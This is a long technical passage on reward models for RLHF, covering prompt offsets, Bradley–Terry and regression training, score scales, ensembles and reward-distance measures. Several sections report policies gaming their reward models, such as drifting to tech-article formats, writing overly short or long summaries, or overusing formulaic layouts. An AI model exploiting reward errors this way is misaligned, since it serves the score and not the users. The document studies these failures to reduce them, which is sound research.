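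In a second experiment, which included the Bradley–Terry loss, the researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs and tested them on the 378 HelpSteer prompts. The responses selected by the models had a mean rating of 3.22 after regression with correct means and 3.04 after Bradley–Terry training. Within-prompt accuracies were close, at 68.1% and 66.8% respectively.

Only about a third of the 0.18 gap comes from training the level. Regression without a target for the mean leaves the offsets free, just as Bradley–Terry does, and it reached 3.16. The rest of the gap is between these two methods, so some other difference between their losses, or between the settings the researchers chose for each, must affect what level the network learns.

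The researchers lost the weights of two of the regression versions in this second experiment and retrained them with the same settings. The three versions still ranked in the same order, but the retrained models agreed with the originals on only 81 to 85% of within-prompt orderings. Two models whose accuracy differs by only one or two percentage points can therefore disagree about many individual pairs.

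If training on the correct means improved only the level of scores on each prompt, centring the retrained models' scores should remove the advantage. The lead over the version with shuffled means did shrink, from 0.10 to 0.03 points, which could be chance. But the lead over the version without a target grew from 0.04 to 0.06, so training on the correct means must also have changed how the model scored responses relative to others on the same prompt.

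These results don't show that better selection leads to a better language model. The researchers filtered a pool of training data once by raw scores and once by centred scores. Of all the examples in either set, only 30% appeared in both. They trained a small model on each set. Both policies won 50 to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from, and the automatic judges preferred neither. Training on these sets had almost no effect, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit from either.

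### When the level leaks into the ranking

A prompt offset cancels when you compare two responses to the same prompt, provided the offset depends only on the prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in practice it often doesn't. A reward model reads the prompt and response as one text. If every response to "write a tech article" in the training data is a tech article, the model can't separate the prompt's contribution to a high score from the format's, because the two always occur together. They call the result prompt-template bias.

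The bias is harmless while responses have the expected format. But during training, the policy may answer a request for an advertisement with a tech article. The reward model's bonus for tech articles then applies to only one of the responses, so it no longer cancels. The policy may learn to write tech articles whatever the user asks for. Wang and colleagues say they noticed a drift towards particular formats when they used RLHF in commercial products.

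Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompt–response pairs in 20 formats, with every response in the format its prompt requested. A Bradley–Terry model trained on it gave tech articles much higher scores on average than other formats. In one test, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, but the model scored a tech article (−3.01) slightly higher than an actual advertisement (−3.15).

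In another of their examples, however, the prompt asked for a journal entry about the night sky, and the same model scored the tech article lowest of the five formats. Any bonus the model gave tech articles was too small to put that one first. The two examples show that the bias can reverse a ranking, but not how often it does.

To correct the bias, Wang and colleagues add a second linear head at the last token of the prompt. They train it to predict the average score of the responses, and a penalty pulls the scores and this prediction towards each other. During policy training, they subtract the prediction from the score. With this change, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the tech article −5.76, which is the correct order.

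That improvement must come from the penalty, which changed what the network learned, because the subtraction can't affect the margin between two responses to the same prompt. The prediction is made at the last token of the prompt, before the network has processed any of the response, so it is the same for both responses and cancels from the margin. The penalty also discourages large margins, since no single prediction can be close to two scores that are far apart.

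The correction lowered the reward model's accuracy on the Chat part of RewardBench from 90% to 74%, although it slightly improved accuracy on safety and reasoning. A language model trained with the corrected reward model gained two points on DROP, a reading comprehension test, but did slightly worse on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. A version that also corrected for response length gave the best results, raising the MT-Bench score from 3.09 to 3.67 out of 10, so it is hard to say how much the correction for prompts contributed.

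Wang and colleagues also assume that, once the bias is removed, different kinds of prompt should have similar average scores. This would be right if responses to every kind were equally good, but on HelpSteer they weren't, and removing the differences in average score discarded information that helped to find good responses. This matters less for policy training, where offsets do little harm.

### Two ways to misread agreement

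A prompt's average reward is partly predictable from its text alone. According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, *Expected reward prediction, with applications to model routing* (Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2026) predicts it from a numerical representation of the text. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried a similar prediction on HelpSteer2 and explained 7 to 31% of the variation in average scores between new prompts. They explained 38 to 53% on the prompts used to fit the prediction, so testing on new prompts is essential.

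Scores can be predictable without measuring quality. If a reward model gives low scores to long prompts, for example, prompt length will predict low scores accurately. This isn't a problem for routing when one reward model supplies all the predictions, because the router compares the expected scores of several language models on the same prompt, and an offset that depends only on the prompt cancels. But a low expected score doesn't by itself show that a prompt is difficult, or that every language model will answer it badly.

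Differences between prompts can also make a scoring model look better than it is. *When LLM judge scores look good but best-of-N decisions fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examines this for language models that act as judges by separating a judge's agreement with people into agreement between prompts and agreement within them. Suppose that two responses to an easy prompt deserve 9 and 8, and two responses to a hard prompt deserve 2 and 1. A judge gives the first pair 8 and 9 and the second pair 1 and 2. Its scores have a correlation of 0.96 with the deserved ones because it scores the responses to the easy prompt higher than those to the hard one, but it picks the worse response to each prompt.

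In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found a difference between the two abilities when they had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a general-purpose language model, rate the HelpSteer responses. It gave equal ratings to 36% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, and its within-prompt accuracy was only 48% if ties count as errors. But the 30% of responses it rated highest had a mean human rating of 3.23, about the same as for the older Skywork model. It would therefore be a poor tool for choosing between two similar responses but a reasonable one for filtering a pool. Neither within-prompt accuracy nor a single figure for agreement over a whole dataset can show this difference.

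### Asking raters to compare across prompts

The most direct way to determine the offsets is to collect comparisons between responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula works unchanged for cross-prompt comparisons. If 73.1% of raters judged C a better answer to its prompt than A was to its own, C would have to score one point higher than A, which would determine the offset of prompt 2 relative to prompt 1.

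Each comparison of this kind connects two prompts. At least 32,999 would be needed to connect all 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's preference data and leave only one free constant for the whole dataset. Estimating each offset separately would take many more, because a single vote is a noisy measure of a preference probability. In practice, a network could learn from far fewer, because it would generalize across similar prompts.

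Sun and colleagues need comparisons across prompts because their definition of order consistency also covers responses to different prompts. Comparisons within a single prompt can't guarantee the right order for those responses.

Comparing responses across prompts could also improve the labels. In the full version of their work, Sun and colleagues argue that it is superior in theory. Their formula for labelling accuracy suggests one reason, which is that raters make fewer mistakes when the quality of the responses varies more. Quality usually varies more across a whole dataset than among responses to one prompt. Their 12,000 training runs included different ways of pairing responses.

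This reasoning assumes that people can judge responses to different prompts as reliably as responses to the same one. That is plausible for two answers to arithmetic questions, one right and one wrong. It is much less clear how a rater should compare a good poem with an adequate explanation of a tax rule. They might pick the one that answers its prompt better, the one that would help its user more, or the one whose topic they like. In the 2017 experiments with robots and games, raters could compare clips that started from different situations because the goal was the same in all of them. With language, developers would first have to tell raters what "better" means between prompts, and the offsets the model learned would reflect that instruction.

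### What a higher score on another prompt can support

The scores of a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons give no basis for concluding which of two responses to different prompts is better. *Poolwise* doesn't change that. It found a rank correlation between 0.39 and 0.54 for raw scores and ratings over the whole HelpSteer pool, which means the scores put many pairs in the wrong order.

Claims about groups of responses have better support. The highest-scoring 30% of a pool can be better on average than the whole pool, and better than the 30% that score highest relative to other responses to the same prompt. The experiments cover six reward models and three kinds of data, so a claim like this about any particular pool needs human ratings or other checks on a sample of it. A claim that every response above 2.0 is good, or that a cut-off will keep the same share of responses elsewhere,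 needs a new check whenever the prompts change.

Developers can compare margins between prompts without trusting the score levels. In the running example, the reward model predicts a stronger preference for C over D than for A over B, because the margins are 2.0 and 1.0 and each prompt's offset cancels in the subtraction. This comparison depends on how well margins track people's preferences, which developers can test with new votes on each pair.

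## Comparing scores from different reward models

Suppose a new reward model scores the four responses in the running example 12.0, 11.0, 7.0 and 5.0, where the original model gave 2.0, 1.0, −3.0 and −5.0. Each score is ten points higher, so the margins between responses are the same, and comparing responses to one prompt cannot give a reason to prefer either model's scores. But the new model's score for D, its lowest-scoring response, is 5.0, which is higher than the 2.0 the original model gives A, its highest-scoring response.

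Models can also agree on every ranking but differ in scale. Scores of 4.0, 2.0, −6.0 and −10.0 keep the responses in the original order but double every margin. Doubling the margins does change the loss, but raters' consistency and the length of training both affect the scale, so two developers can easily end up with different scales.

Nadaf measured how large such differences can be. He ran Skywork and ArmoRM on the same RewardBench pairs and averaged the size of their margins:

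| Kind of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 6.4 | 0.08 | 80 |
| Safety | 9.4 | 0.10 | 94 |
| Correctness | 4.5 | 0.02 | 225 |
| Verbosity | 5.2 | 0.05 | 104 |

The larger margins don't reflect a better model. On a separate set of diagnostic pairs, Skywork chose correctly 93.5% of the time and ArmoRM 94.2%. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because Nadaf approximated ArmoRM's scoring direction and left out a correction that the model applies to its final score. ArmoRM's users may therefore see margins of a different size.

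A developer who averaged these raw scores would in effect be using Skywork alone. Suppose that ArmoRM scores response P 0.24 points above response Q, three times its average margin on helpfulness pairs, while Skywork scores Q 0.64 points above P, a tenth of its own average. The average of the two margins is

(0.24 − 0.64) / 2 = −0.20

and Q wins, although Skywork barely separates the two responses and ArmoRM separates them clearly. On a typical helpfulness pair, Skywork outweighs ArmoRM by about eighty to one.

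No single multiplier makes ArmoRM's margins match Skywork's on every type of pair. Multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 80 would balance the helpfulness pairs, but not the others. On correctness pairs, ArmoRM's average margin would become 1.6, and Skywork's 4.5 would still count almost three times as much. Rounding can't explain the mismatch, because a printed 0.02 could stand for anything from 0.015 to 0.025, which puts the ratio of Skywork's margin to ArmoRM's between 180 and 300.

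### Log-odds as a common unit

One could object that pairwise training already supplies a common unit, because its margins are log-odds, which mean the same thing whichever model they come from. ArmoRM is not a counterexample, because its developers fitted its outputs to ratings. If two pairwise-trained models score the same pair of responses, a margin of 1.0 from one model predicts that 73% of raters will choose the first response, while a margin of 3.0 from the other predicts 95%. The models therefore disagree, and developers could settle the disagreement by asking enough raters.

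The objection holds if both models are calibrated to the same raters on the kind of responses being compared. Even then, their margins may differ, because a model that can't tell a valid proof from a flawed one could be perfectly calibrated with margins near zero. Those small margins would show that it had little basis for choosing.

Developers can seldom assume that two reward models were trained on labels from the same source and that both are calibrated. Public reward models are trained on different datasets, whose labels come from different people or from language models. Few developers publish calibration results, and a calibrated reward model may not stay calibrated once a policy produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

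A developer could check the assumption by collecting new votes and comparing them with both models' predictions. The developer could also use these votes to convert the margins to a common scale, by fitting a temperature to each model and dividing its margins by that temperature. If the best temperatures are 2.0 for one model and 0.5 for the other, a margin of 3.0 from the first and a margin of 0.75 from the second both become 1.5, or an 82% preference. This conversion is better justified than any other because it matches both models to observed votes. However, it requires new votes, applies only to those raters and that kind of response, and doesn't make the score levels comparable.

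### Two training runs of one model

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how alike reward models are when they share the same data, size and training recipe. They pretrained five copies of T5, an open language model, with different random seeds. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy. At the largest size, three billion parameters, they ordered 71.4% of held-out pairs of Reddit summaries correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. This was true at every size, for both summaries and a chat assistant's responses.

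The reward models' different picks could be harmless if several of the 16 responses were about equally good. But each model's picks also got clearly lower average scores from models from other pretraining runs than from models from its run. These averages are comparable only if the models' scores share a zero and a unit, which the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used in training only partly ensures.

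They also measured agreement in a way that doesn't depend on the scores' offsets or units. At regular intervals during policy training, they sampled five responses to each prompt and calculated the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell as training went on, especially when the penalty for departing from the reference policy was weak, and it was lower for models from different pretraining runs. Because these models ranked the responses differently, converting their scores to a common offset and unit could not have made them agree. The retrained models in *Poolwise* also gave different rankings from the originals.

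If a developer retrains a reward model and the policy's average score then rises from 1.2 to 1.8, the developer can't tell from those scores whether the policy improved. To find out, the developer has to score the old and new responses with the same version of the reward model.

### What each conversion assumes

Economists have the same problem when they compare how well off different people are. A person's choices determine their utilities only up to a shift and a positive multiple, so adding two people's utilities requires a rule for matching the units. One such rule sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, but this is a judgement about how much each person counts that their choices don't support. A rule for matching the scores of two reward models is likewise an added assumption.

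Models asked to rate on the same scale can still differ widely in how much of it they use. In *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose models rated 240 videos from 1 to 5. Without written criteria, the standard deviation of the ratings was 0.203 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.500 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so averaging the two would have given Gemini about seven times as much influence. With written criteria, the standard deviations were 0.275 and 1.158, still a fourfold difference. These models write their ratings as text instead of using a scoring head, but their ratings would need converting before being combined, just as raw scores do.

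**Standardising.** The most familiar conversion subtracts a model's mean score on a shared set of responses and divides by its standard deviation. This assumes that both models' scores ought to have the same average and spread on that set. The choice of set can decide which response wins. Nadaf's figures show this if we divide by average margins, which serve the same purpose as standard deviations here. Suppose that Skywork scores P 5 points above Q, and ArmoRM scores Q 0.04 points above P:

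| Shared set | Skywork's lead for P | ArmoRM's lead for Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs | 5 / 6.4 = 0.78 | 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.50 | P |
| Correctness pairs | 5 / 4.5 = 1.11 | 0.04 / 0.02 = 2.00 | Q |

Neither set is wrong. A developer could defend both sets if P and Q answer a question that is partly about facts and partly about advice.

Standardising over many prompts also gives more influence to a reward model whose average score varies less from prompt to prompt, because the standard deviation includes differences between prompts. On HelpSteer2, these differences made up between 34% and 64% of the variation in a reward model's scores. If we standardise a model at each end of that range, the typical spread within a prompt is √0.66 = 0.81 for the first and √0.36 = 0.60 for the second, so the first has about 35% more influence on which response wins. A developer who only wants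 to compare responses to the same prompt can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's mean before calculating the standard deviation.

**Min–max scaling** sets a model's lowest score on a dataset to 0 and its highest to 1. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) used it in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* to find the responses on which two reward models differ most. They collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts and rescaled ten models' scores. For every two models, they selected the ten response pairs on which the models' rescaled margins differed most. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose language model, then judged which response in each pair was better.

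Rescaling doesn't change which response a model scores higher, but it does affect which pairs the researchers select. Suppose that models X and Y both have scores with a range of 20 points, and consider two response pairs:

| | Margin from X | Margin from Y | Difference after scaling | Difference if X's range is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 8 | −1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Pair 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

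The method selects pair 1, on which X and Y favour different responses. If X gives one garbled response an extremely low score, which stretches its range to 100 points, all its other margins shrink by a factor of five. The method then selects pair 2, on which X and Y favour the same response, so a judge's verdict can't show which model is better.

Such wasted pairs were probably rare in the study. The ten models agreed with the judge 49.9% of the time on average, as expected if the two models in each contest nearly always favoured opposite responses. But outliers could also have influenced which disagreements the researchers selected. If an outlier shrank one model's margins, the researchers would have compared that model with its opponents mainly on pairs where the opponents' margins were largest, and the opponents may be more reliable on those pairs.

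The conversion's sensitivity to outliers may have affected the main result, a ranking that differs substantially from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of its pairs, and Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well it handles unfamiliar responses. They may be right, since two other models in the Skywork V2 series also finished in the bottom four. Repeating the competition with a conversion less sensitive to outliers would show how much the scaling affected the ranking.

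Replacing scores with ranks within each prompt removes outliers, offsets and units, but it also makes a small lead over the next response count as much as a large one. The result can also depend on which other responses are in the set. If reward model X scores response A above response B, and reward model Y scores B above A, the two responses tie on average rank. Adding a response C, which X scores lowest and Y scores between B and A, changes the average rank to 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B. B now wins, although the scores for A and B are the same as before.

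**Win rate against a reference.** Another measure is how often a response scores higher than a fixed reference response to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues used this measure with responses from the starting policy as references. Win rate depends only on the sign of each margin, so offsets, units and stretching of the scale do not affect it. It does depend on the choice of reference. Suppose one policy's responses to three prompts score 3, 3 and 3, and another's score 5, 5 and 0. If the references all score 2, the first policy wins 100% of the time and the second wins 67%. If the references all score 4, the first wins 0% and the second still wins 67%. Win rates from different reward models are all percentages, but they reflect different preferences. For example, the same policy can win 90% of the time under one reward model and 60% under another because one of them favours long responses.

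Developers who want to know which policy is better can score them all with one reward model instead of converting scores between models. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained 15 policies, using five small language models and three collections of text. They reported margins separately for each policy's own reward model and used one shared reward model to compare policies. Their reason was that adding a constant to all scores leaves the loss unchanged. But that constant cancels in a margin, so the better reason not to compare margins across reward models is that their scales can differ. A shared reward model scores all the policies in the same unit. It also applies the same errors to all of them, and a policy trained against it has had a chance to learn to exploit those errors.

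### What happens when developers combine reward models

Developers build ensembles in the hope that a policy can't exploit the errors of every member at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this under favourable conditions in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a "gold" reward model with seven billion weights, in place of human raters, to label about 46,000 pairs of responses, then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. The five differed only in the starting weights of the scoring head and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

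"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested three ways of combining scores from several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance, which lowers a response's score when the models disagree about it. Each ensemble picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With clean labels, the ensembles' picks scored up to about 30% higher on the gold reward model than single reward models' picks. With some labels flipped, the gain was up to about 75%, but ensembles that used the mean eventually got worse as the number of responses grew, while the other two kinds did not.

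The direction of these results is more reliable than the percentages, because a percentage gain in a reward score depends on where zero is on the scale. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% gain, but if we add one point to every score, the same rise is from 1.4 to 1.7, a 21% gain.

In PPO training, taking the minimum of the reward models' scores or penalizing their variance reduced this deterioration but didn't remove it. Adding a small penalty (weight 0.01) for departing from the reference policy removed it with almost no loss in performance. With a single reward model, this added penalty needed a weight of 0.2, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse.

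The variance formula is only safe if the models share their offsets. Suppose that X scores A at 1 and B at 0, while Y, whose scores for this prompt lie ten points higher, gives A 12 and B 10. With λ = 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues used for picking the best response, the combined scores are

A: 6.5 − 0.5 × 30.25 = −8.6
B: 5.0 − 0.5 × 25.00 = −7.5

and B wins, although both models score A higher. Without Y's ten-point offset, A gets 1.4 and B gets 0. The five models in the experiment started from the same language model and saw the same data, which makes similar offsets likely but doesn't guarantee them.

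The variance penalty also depends on the unit. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, which has the same effect on the ranking as doubling λ. A λ that suits one group of reward models may therefore be far too large or small for another. Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtracted the standard deviation, which doubles along with the mean, so their ranking doesn't depend on the unit.

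Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles. Their ensembles were more robust than single reward models, and worked better when the members came from different pretraining runs. But policies still learned to produce responses that every member scored too highly. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, while those trained for overall summary quality made them too long. Chat assistants overused formulaic layouts.

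The difference in results probably comes from the labels. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, much of the error came from small models and random label flips, which tend to produce different errors in each training run. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for summaries and chat. If people tend to choose longer summaries, every reward model learns that preference, and matching the models' scales does not remove it.

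Later work mainly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring heads on one backbone with 1.3 billion weights. This reduced overoptimisation compared with ordinary PPO training, as measured by a larger reward model. The researchers plotted the results in two separate figures, partly because the reward scales differed.

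When several linear heads share a backbone, averaging their scores is pointless once training is over. For three heads with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃,

(w₁·h + w₂·h + w₃·h) / 3 = [(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) / 3]·h

which is the output of one ordinary scoring head (the biases average in the same way). The heads provide extra information only if the developer uses their disagreement, for instance through the minimum or the variance. This may help explain a finding that *UMM-RM* (2025) cites in its review of this work. Ensembles whose members each had their own small adjustments inside the network (LoRA adapters) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. With separate adjustments, each member has its own h, so the average no longer reduces to a single head. *UMM-RM* also cites work that averages the weights of whole reward models, which gives one model to run instead of several.

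### Comparing models without matching their scores

Benchmarks compare reward models by how often each one ranks the right response first, not by the scores themselves. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, multiplying every score by 80 or replacing each score r with exp(r) would leave this accuracy unchanged, so Skywork and ArmoRM can appear on one leaderboard. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also uses each model to pick the best of several responses and measures how good the picks are, which gives figures that can be compared across models. On this test, InternLM2-20B averages 0.598 over five benchmarks and Nemotron-4-340B averages 0.574.

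The same work reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Offsets in the scores don't affect this area if it is calculated separately for each prompt. If responses from many prompts are pooled, differences in score level between prompts do affect it.

Measuring accuracy also requires a rule for ties. *Poolwise* counts them as errors and reports 48% accuracy for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Counting each tie as half a correct answer would raise that to roughly 66%.

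Comparing reward models by accuracy ignores the margins and levels of their scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark was a good guide to how well a reward model chooses the best of several responses. For policy training, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depended on the training setup. It recommends that developers adopt the training recipe of a leading reward model instead of simply downloading the model.

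Researchers who want to compare margins usually divide them by a measure of spread. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared reward models that have a scoring head with DPO-style models. Raw margins from the two kinds are not comparable because DPO-style scores include an arbitrary multiplier. Razin and colleagues divided each model's average margin by the standard deviation of its scores on the same dataset.

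After training on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, the models with a scoring head had larger normalised margins on similar data (1.01 against 0.81) and were more accurate (75% against 65%). On mathematics and code, they still had larger margins (0.81 against 0.73) but were less accurate (62% against 72%). A larger margin therefore doesn't mean a model is more often right. Razin and colleagues value large margins because policy training makes slow progress when responses to the same prompt get almost equal scores.

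Dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit but not the prompt offsets. In the running example, the original scores have an average margin of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2.86, so the normalised margin is 0.52. If we centre each prompt's scores on zero, the margins stay the same, but the standard deviation falls to 0.79 and the normalised margin rises to 1.90. If Razin and colleagues calculated the standard deviation over all prompts in a dataset, some of the advantage of models with a scoring head could come from smaller differences in average score between prompts.

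Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed a distance between reward functions that handles both problems. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced it under the name EPIC, for robots and games in which an agent takes many steps. EPIC first removes any part of the reward that can't affect which behaviour is best, by subtracting suitable averages. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance:

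distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 when the correlation ρ is 1, and 1 when ρ is −1. Adding a constant to one set of rewards does not change ρ, and neither does multiplying that set by a positive number.

If we treat a prompt as the situation and a whole response as a single action, with no later steps, EPIC's adjustment reduces to subtracting the average score of the responses to that prompt. Suppose a second model scores A, B, C and D at −4, −6, 6 and 2. Its margins are twice those of the original model, but its offsets are very different. The correlation between the two models' raw scores is −0.82, which gives a distance of 0.95, almost the maximum. After we subtract each prompt's average, the scores are 0.5, −0.5, 1 and −1 for the original model and 1, −1, 2 and −2 for the second. The correlation is now 1 and the distance is 0.

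*STARC* (2023) describes EPIC as three operations: removing the irrelevant part of each reward function, dividing by the size of what remains, and measuring the distance between the results. The size is an average over some distribution of situations and actions, so the distance depends on the choice of responses too. Two reward models could be close on casual conversation and far apart on mathematics.

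*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out another weakness of EPIC. EPIC averages over random combinations of situations and actions, so it uses a learned reward model's outputs on cases unlike its training data, where they may be inaccurate. For language models, this would mean scoring a prompt together with responses to other prompts. A developer could instead average over responses that a policy writes to each prompt, but the distance would then depend on the policy.

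## Training that ties scores to a fixed scale

Scores from pairwise training have no fixed zero because of the labels and the loss, not the scoring head. Developers can train the same linear layer on other labels and get a number with a different meaning. *BeaverTails* (2023), a project on safety data, included a reward model and a cost model. Both started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and used a linear head to produce one number at the last end-of-text token. The reward model learned from comparisons, so its zero is arbitrary. The cost model learned from both comparisons and labels that marked each response as safe or unsafe, so a positive number from it means "probably unsafe".

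### Training on grades

Regression ties the score to a grade. Raters grade each response, for instance from 0 to 4, and the loss for that response is the squared difference between the two numbers:

loss = (score − grade)²

Suppose that raters gave responses A, B, C and D in the running example grades of 3, 2, 2 and 0. Here are four sets of scores a model could give them:

| Scores for A, B, C and D | Average Bradley–Terry loss | Average squared error |
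|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 0 (equal to the grades) | 0.220 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 3, 1 (one point higher) | 0.220 | 1 |
| 2, 1, −3, −5 (the original scores) | 0.220 | 13 |
| 6, 4, 4, 0 (doubled) | 0.073 | 4.25 |

The first three sets have the same margins, so they have the same Bradley–Terry loss. The squared error is zero only when the scores equal the grades, and it rises if we shift the scores for every prompt or for just one. Doubling the scores lowers the Bradley–Terry loss but raises the squared error, so regression fixes the scale's unit as well as its zero point.

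Training now changes the head's bias b. All four original scores are below their grades, so all four responses push b upwards, whereas in pairwise training the pushes cancel.

When a reward head is trained by regression on human grades, its score has the meaning of the grade. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. But squared error is lowest when the head predicts the average grade, so a score of 3 could mean that every rater would give a 3, or that half would give a 4 and half a 2. Regression also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although raters chose between verbal descriptions and nobody asked them whether the steps were equal.

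The difference between two such scores is a difference in grades, not the log-odds of a preference. Putting a one-grade gap into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% probability that the higher-scored response is preferred, but the training provides no basis for that figure.

A head with several outputs can lose its fixed scale when developers combine the outputs into one score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained a head with five outputs, which predict grades from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To get one score, they took a weighted sum of the outputs, using the weights between −1 and 1 that worked best on RewardBench. Such a sum can fall outside the 0 to 4 range. In ArmoRM, the weights change with the prompt. Each objective is on the scale of its ratings, but one point of the final score can mean different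 things on different prompts.

### Grades and comparisons of the same responses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also compared regression with Bradley–Terry training on matched data. Earlier comparisons had used a different dataset for each method, so researchers couldn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. For HelpSteer2, annotators graded two responses to a prompt, then recorded which was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better). The researchers could therefore train both kinds of model on the same prompts and responses, with labels collected for each method. Every model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and had a linear head.

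A "scaled" version of the Bradley–Terry loss multiplies each pair's ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3, according to how strongly annotators preferred the better response. This has the same effect as repeating pairs with stronger preferences in the data. The loss still depends on the scores only through their difference, so it doesn't fix a zero point.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4% |
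| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then ordinary Bradley–Terry | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, then regression on helpfulness | 92.2% |

The best version of each method did about equally well, and the researchers conclude that using all the information in the labels matters more than their format. The 0.3-point gap between 93.0% and 92.7% is too small to rank the methods, particularly because the researchers chose each model's reported checkpoint by its RewardBench score.

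The gain from combining the methods makes sense, because grades and comparisons capture different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness grade, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons capture these preferences but don't show how good either response is.

RewardBench compares responses to the same prompt, so these figures don't show whether the scores kept their scale. The range of the scores is more informative. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that the regression models' predictions typically stayed between 0 and 4. Their best combined model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one.

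That model started as a regression model with scores between 0 and 4. The Bradley–Terry stage then had no term to keep the scores close to the grades, and the scale drifted. In a last step, the researchers extrapolated the weights to about 1.5 times as far from the regression model as training had moved them. This raised accuracy to 94.1% and may explain part of the spread in scores.

NVIDIA released this model as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the drift helps explain why NVIDIA warns on the model card against comparing scores between prompts. The drift also makes the rounding script on the same card a poor fit for the model. The script's limits of 0 and 4 suggest that it turns negative scores into 0. If so, most of the model's range would be rounded to 0, and no RewardBench response would get a 4.

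Wang, Bukharin and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training data by an absolute cut-off, and say that Bradley–Terry models can only support relative filtering. In *Poolwise*, training on prompts' correct mean ratings improved selection, which supports the preference for regression. But raw scores from pairwise models also selected good responses there, so the claim about Bradley–Terry models is too strong.

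### Ordered categories

Developers can avoid assuming equal steps between grades by predicting which category a response falls into. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, did this with the reactions of ordinary users. They took conversations from WildChat, a large public collection of chats between people and language models, and looked at what each user wrote after a response. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted these messages into five categories. The researchers discarded most of the neutral ones and numbered the other four:

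1. The user rejects the response.
2. The user corrects an error.
3. The user engages with the response, for example through a related follow-up question.
4. The user says they are satisfied.

This gave them about 186,000 labelled responses and no preference pairs. For each response, the reward model estimates three probabilities: that the category is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss adds the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened. If the estimates are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and the user's reaction was in category 3, the loss is

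−log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log(1 − 0.1) = 0.72

The score is one plus the sum of the three probabilities, here 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6. It always lies between 1 and 4 and equals the expected category. Raising the probabilities for every response would increase the loss on responses that users disliked, so the data determine the overall level of the scores. The loss requires no assumption about the distance between categories, but adding the probabilities counts each step from one category to the next as one point.

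The resulting score predicts how a user will react, which can differ from the quality of the response. For example, a user may complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to look for such cases and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. These few corrections changed what a high score meant for sensitive requests. Without them, a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test pairs where refusing was correct, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on pairs where answering was correct.

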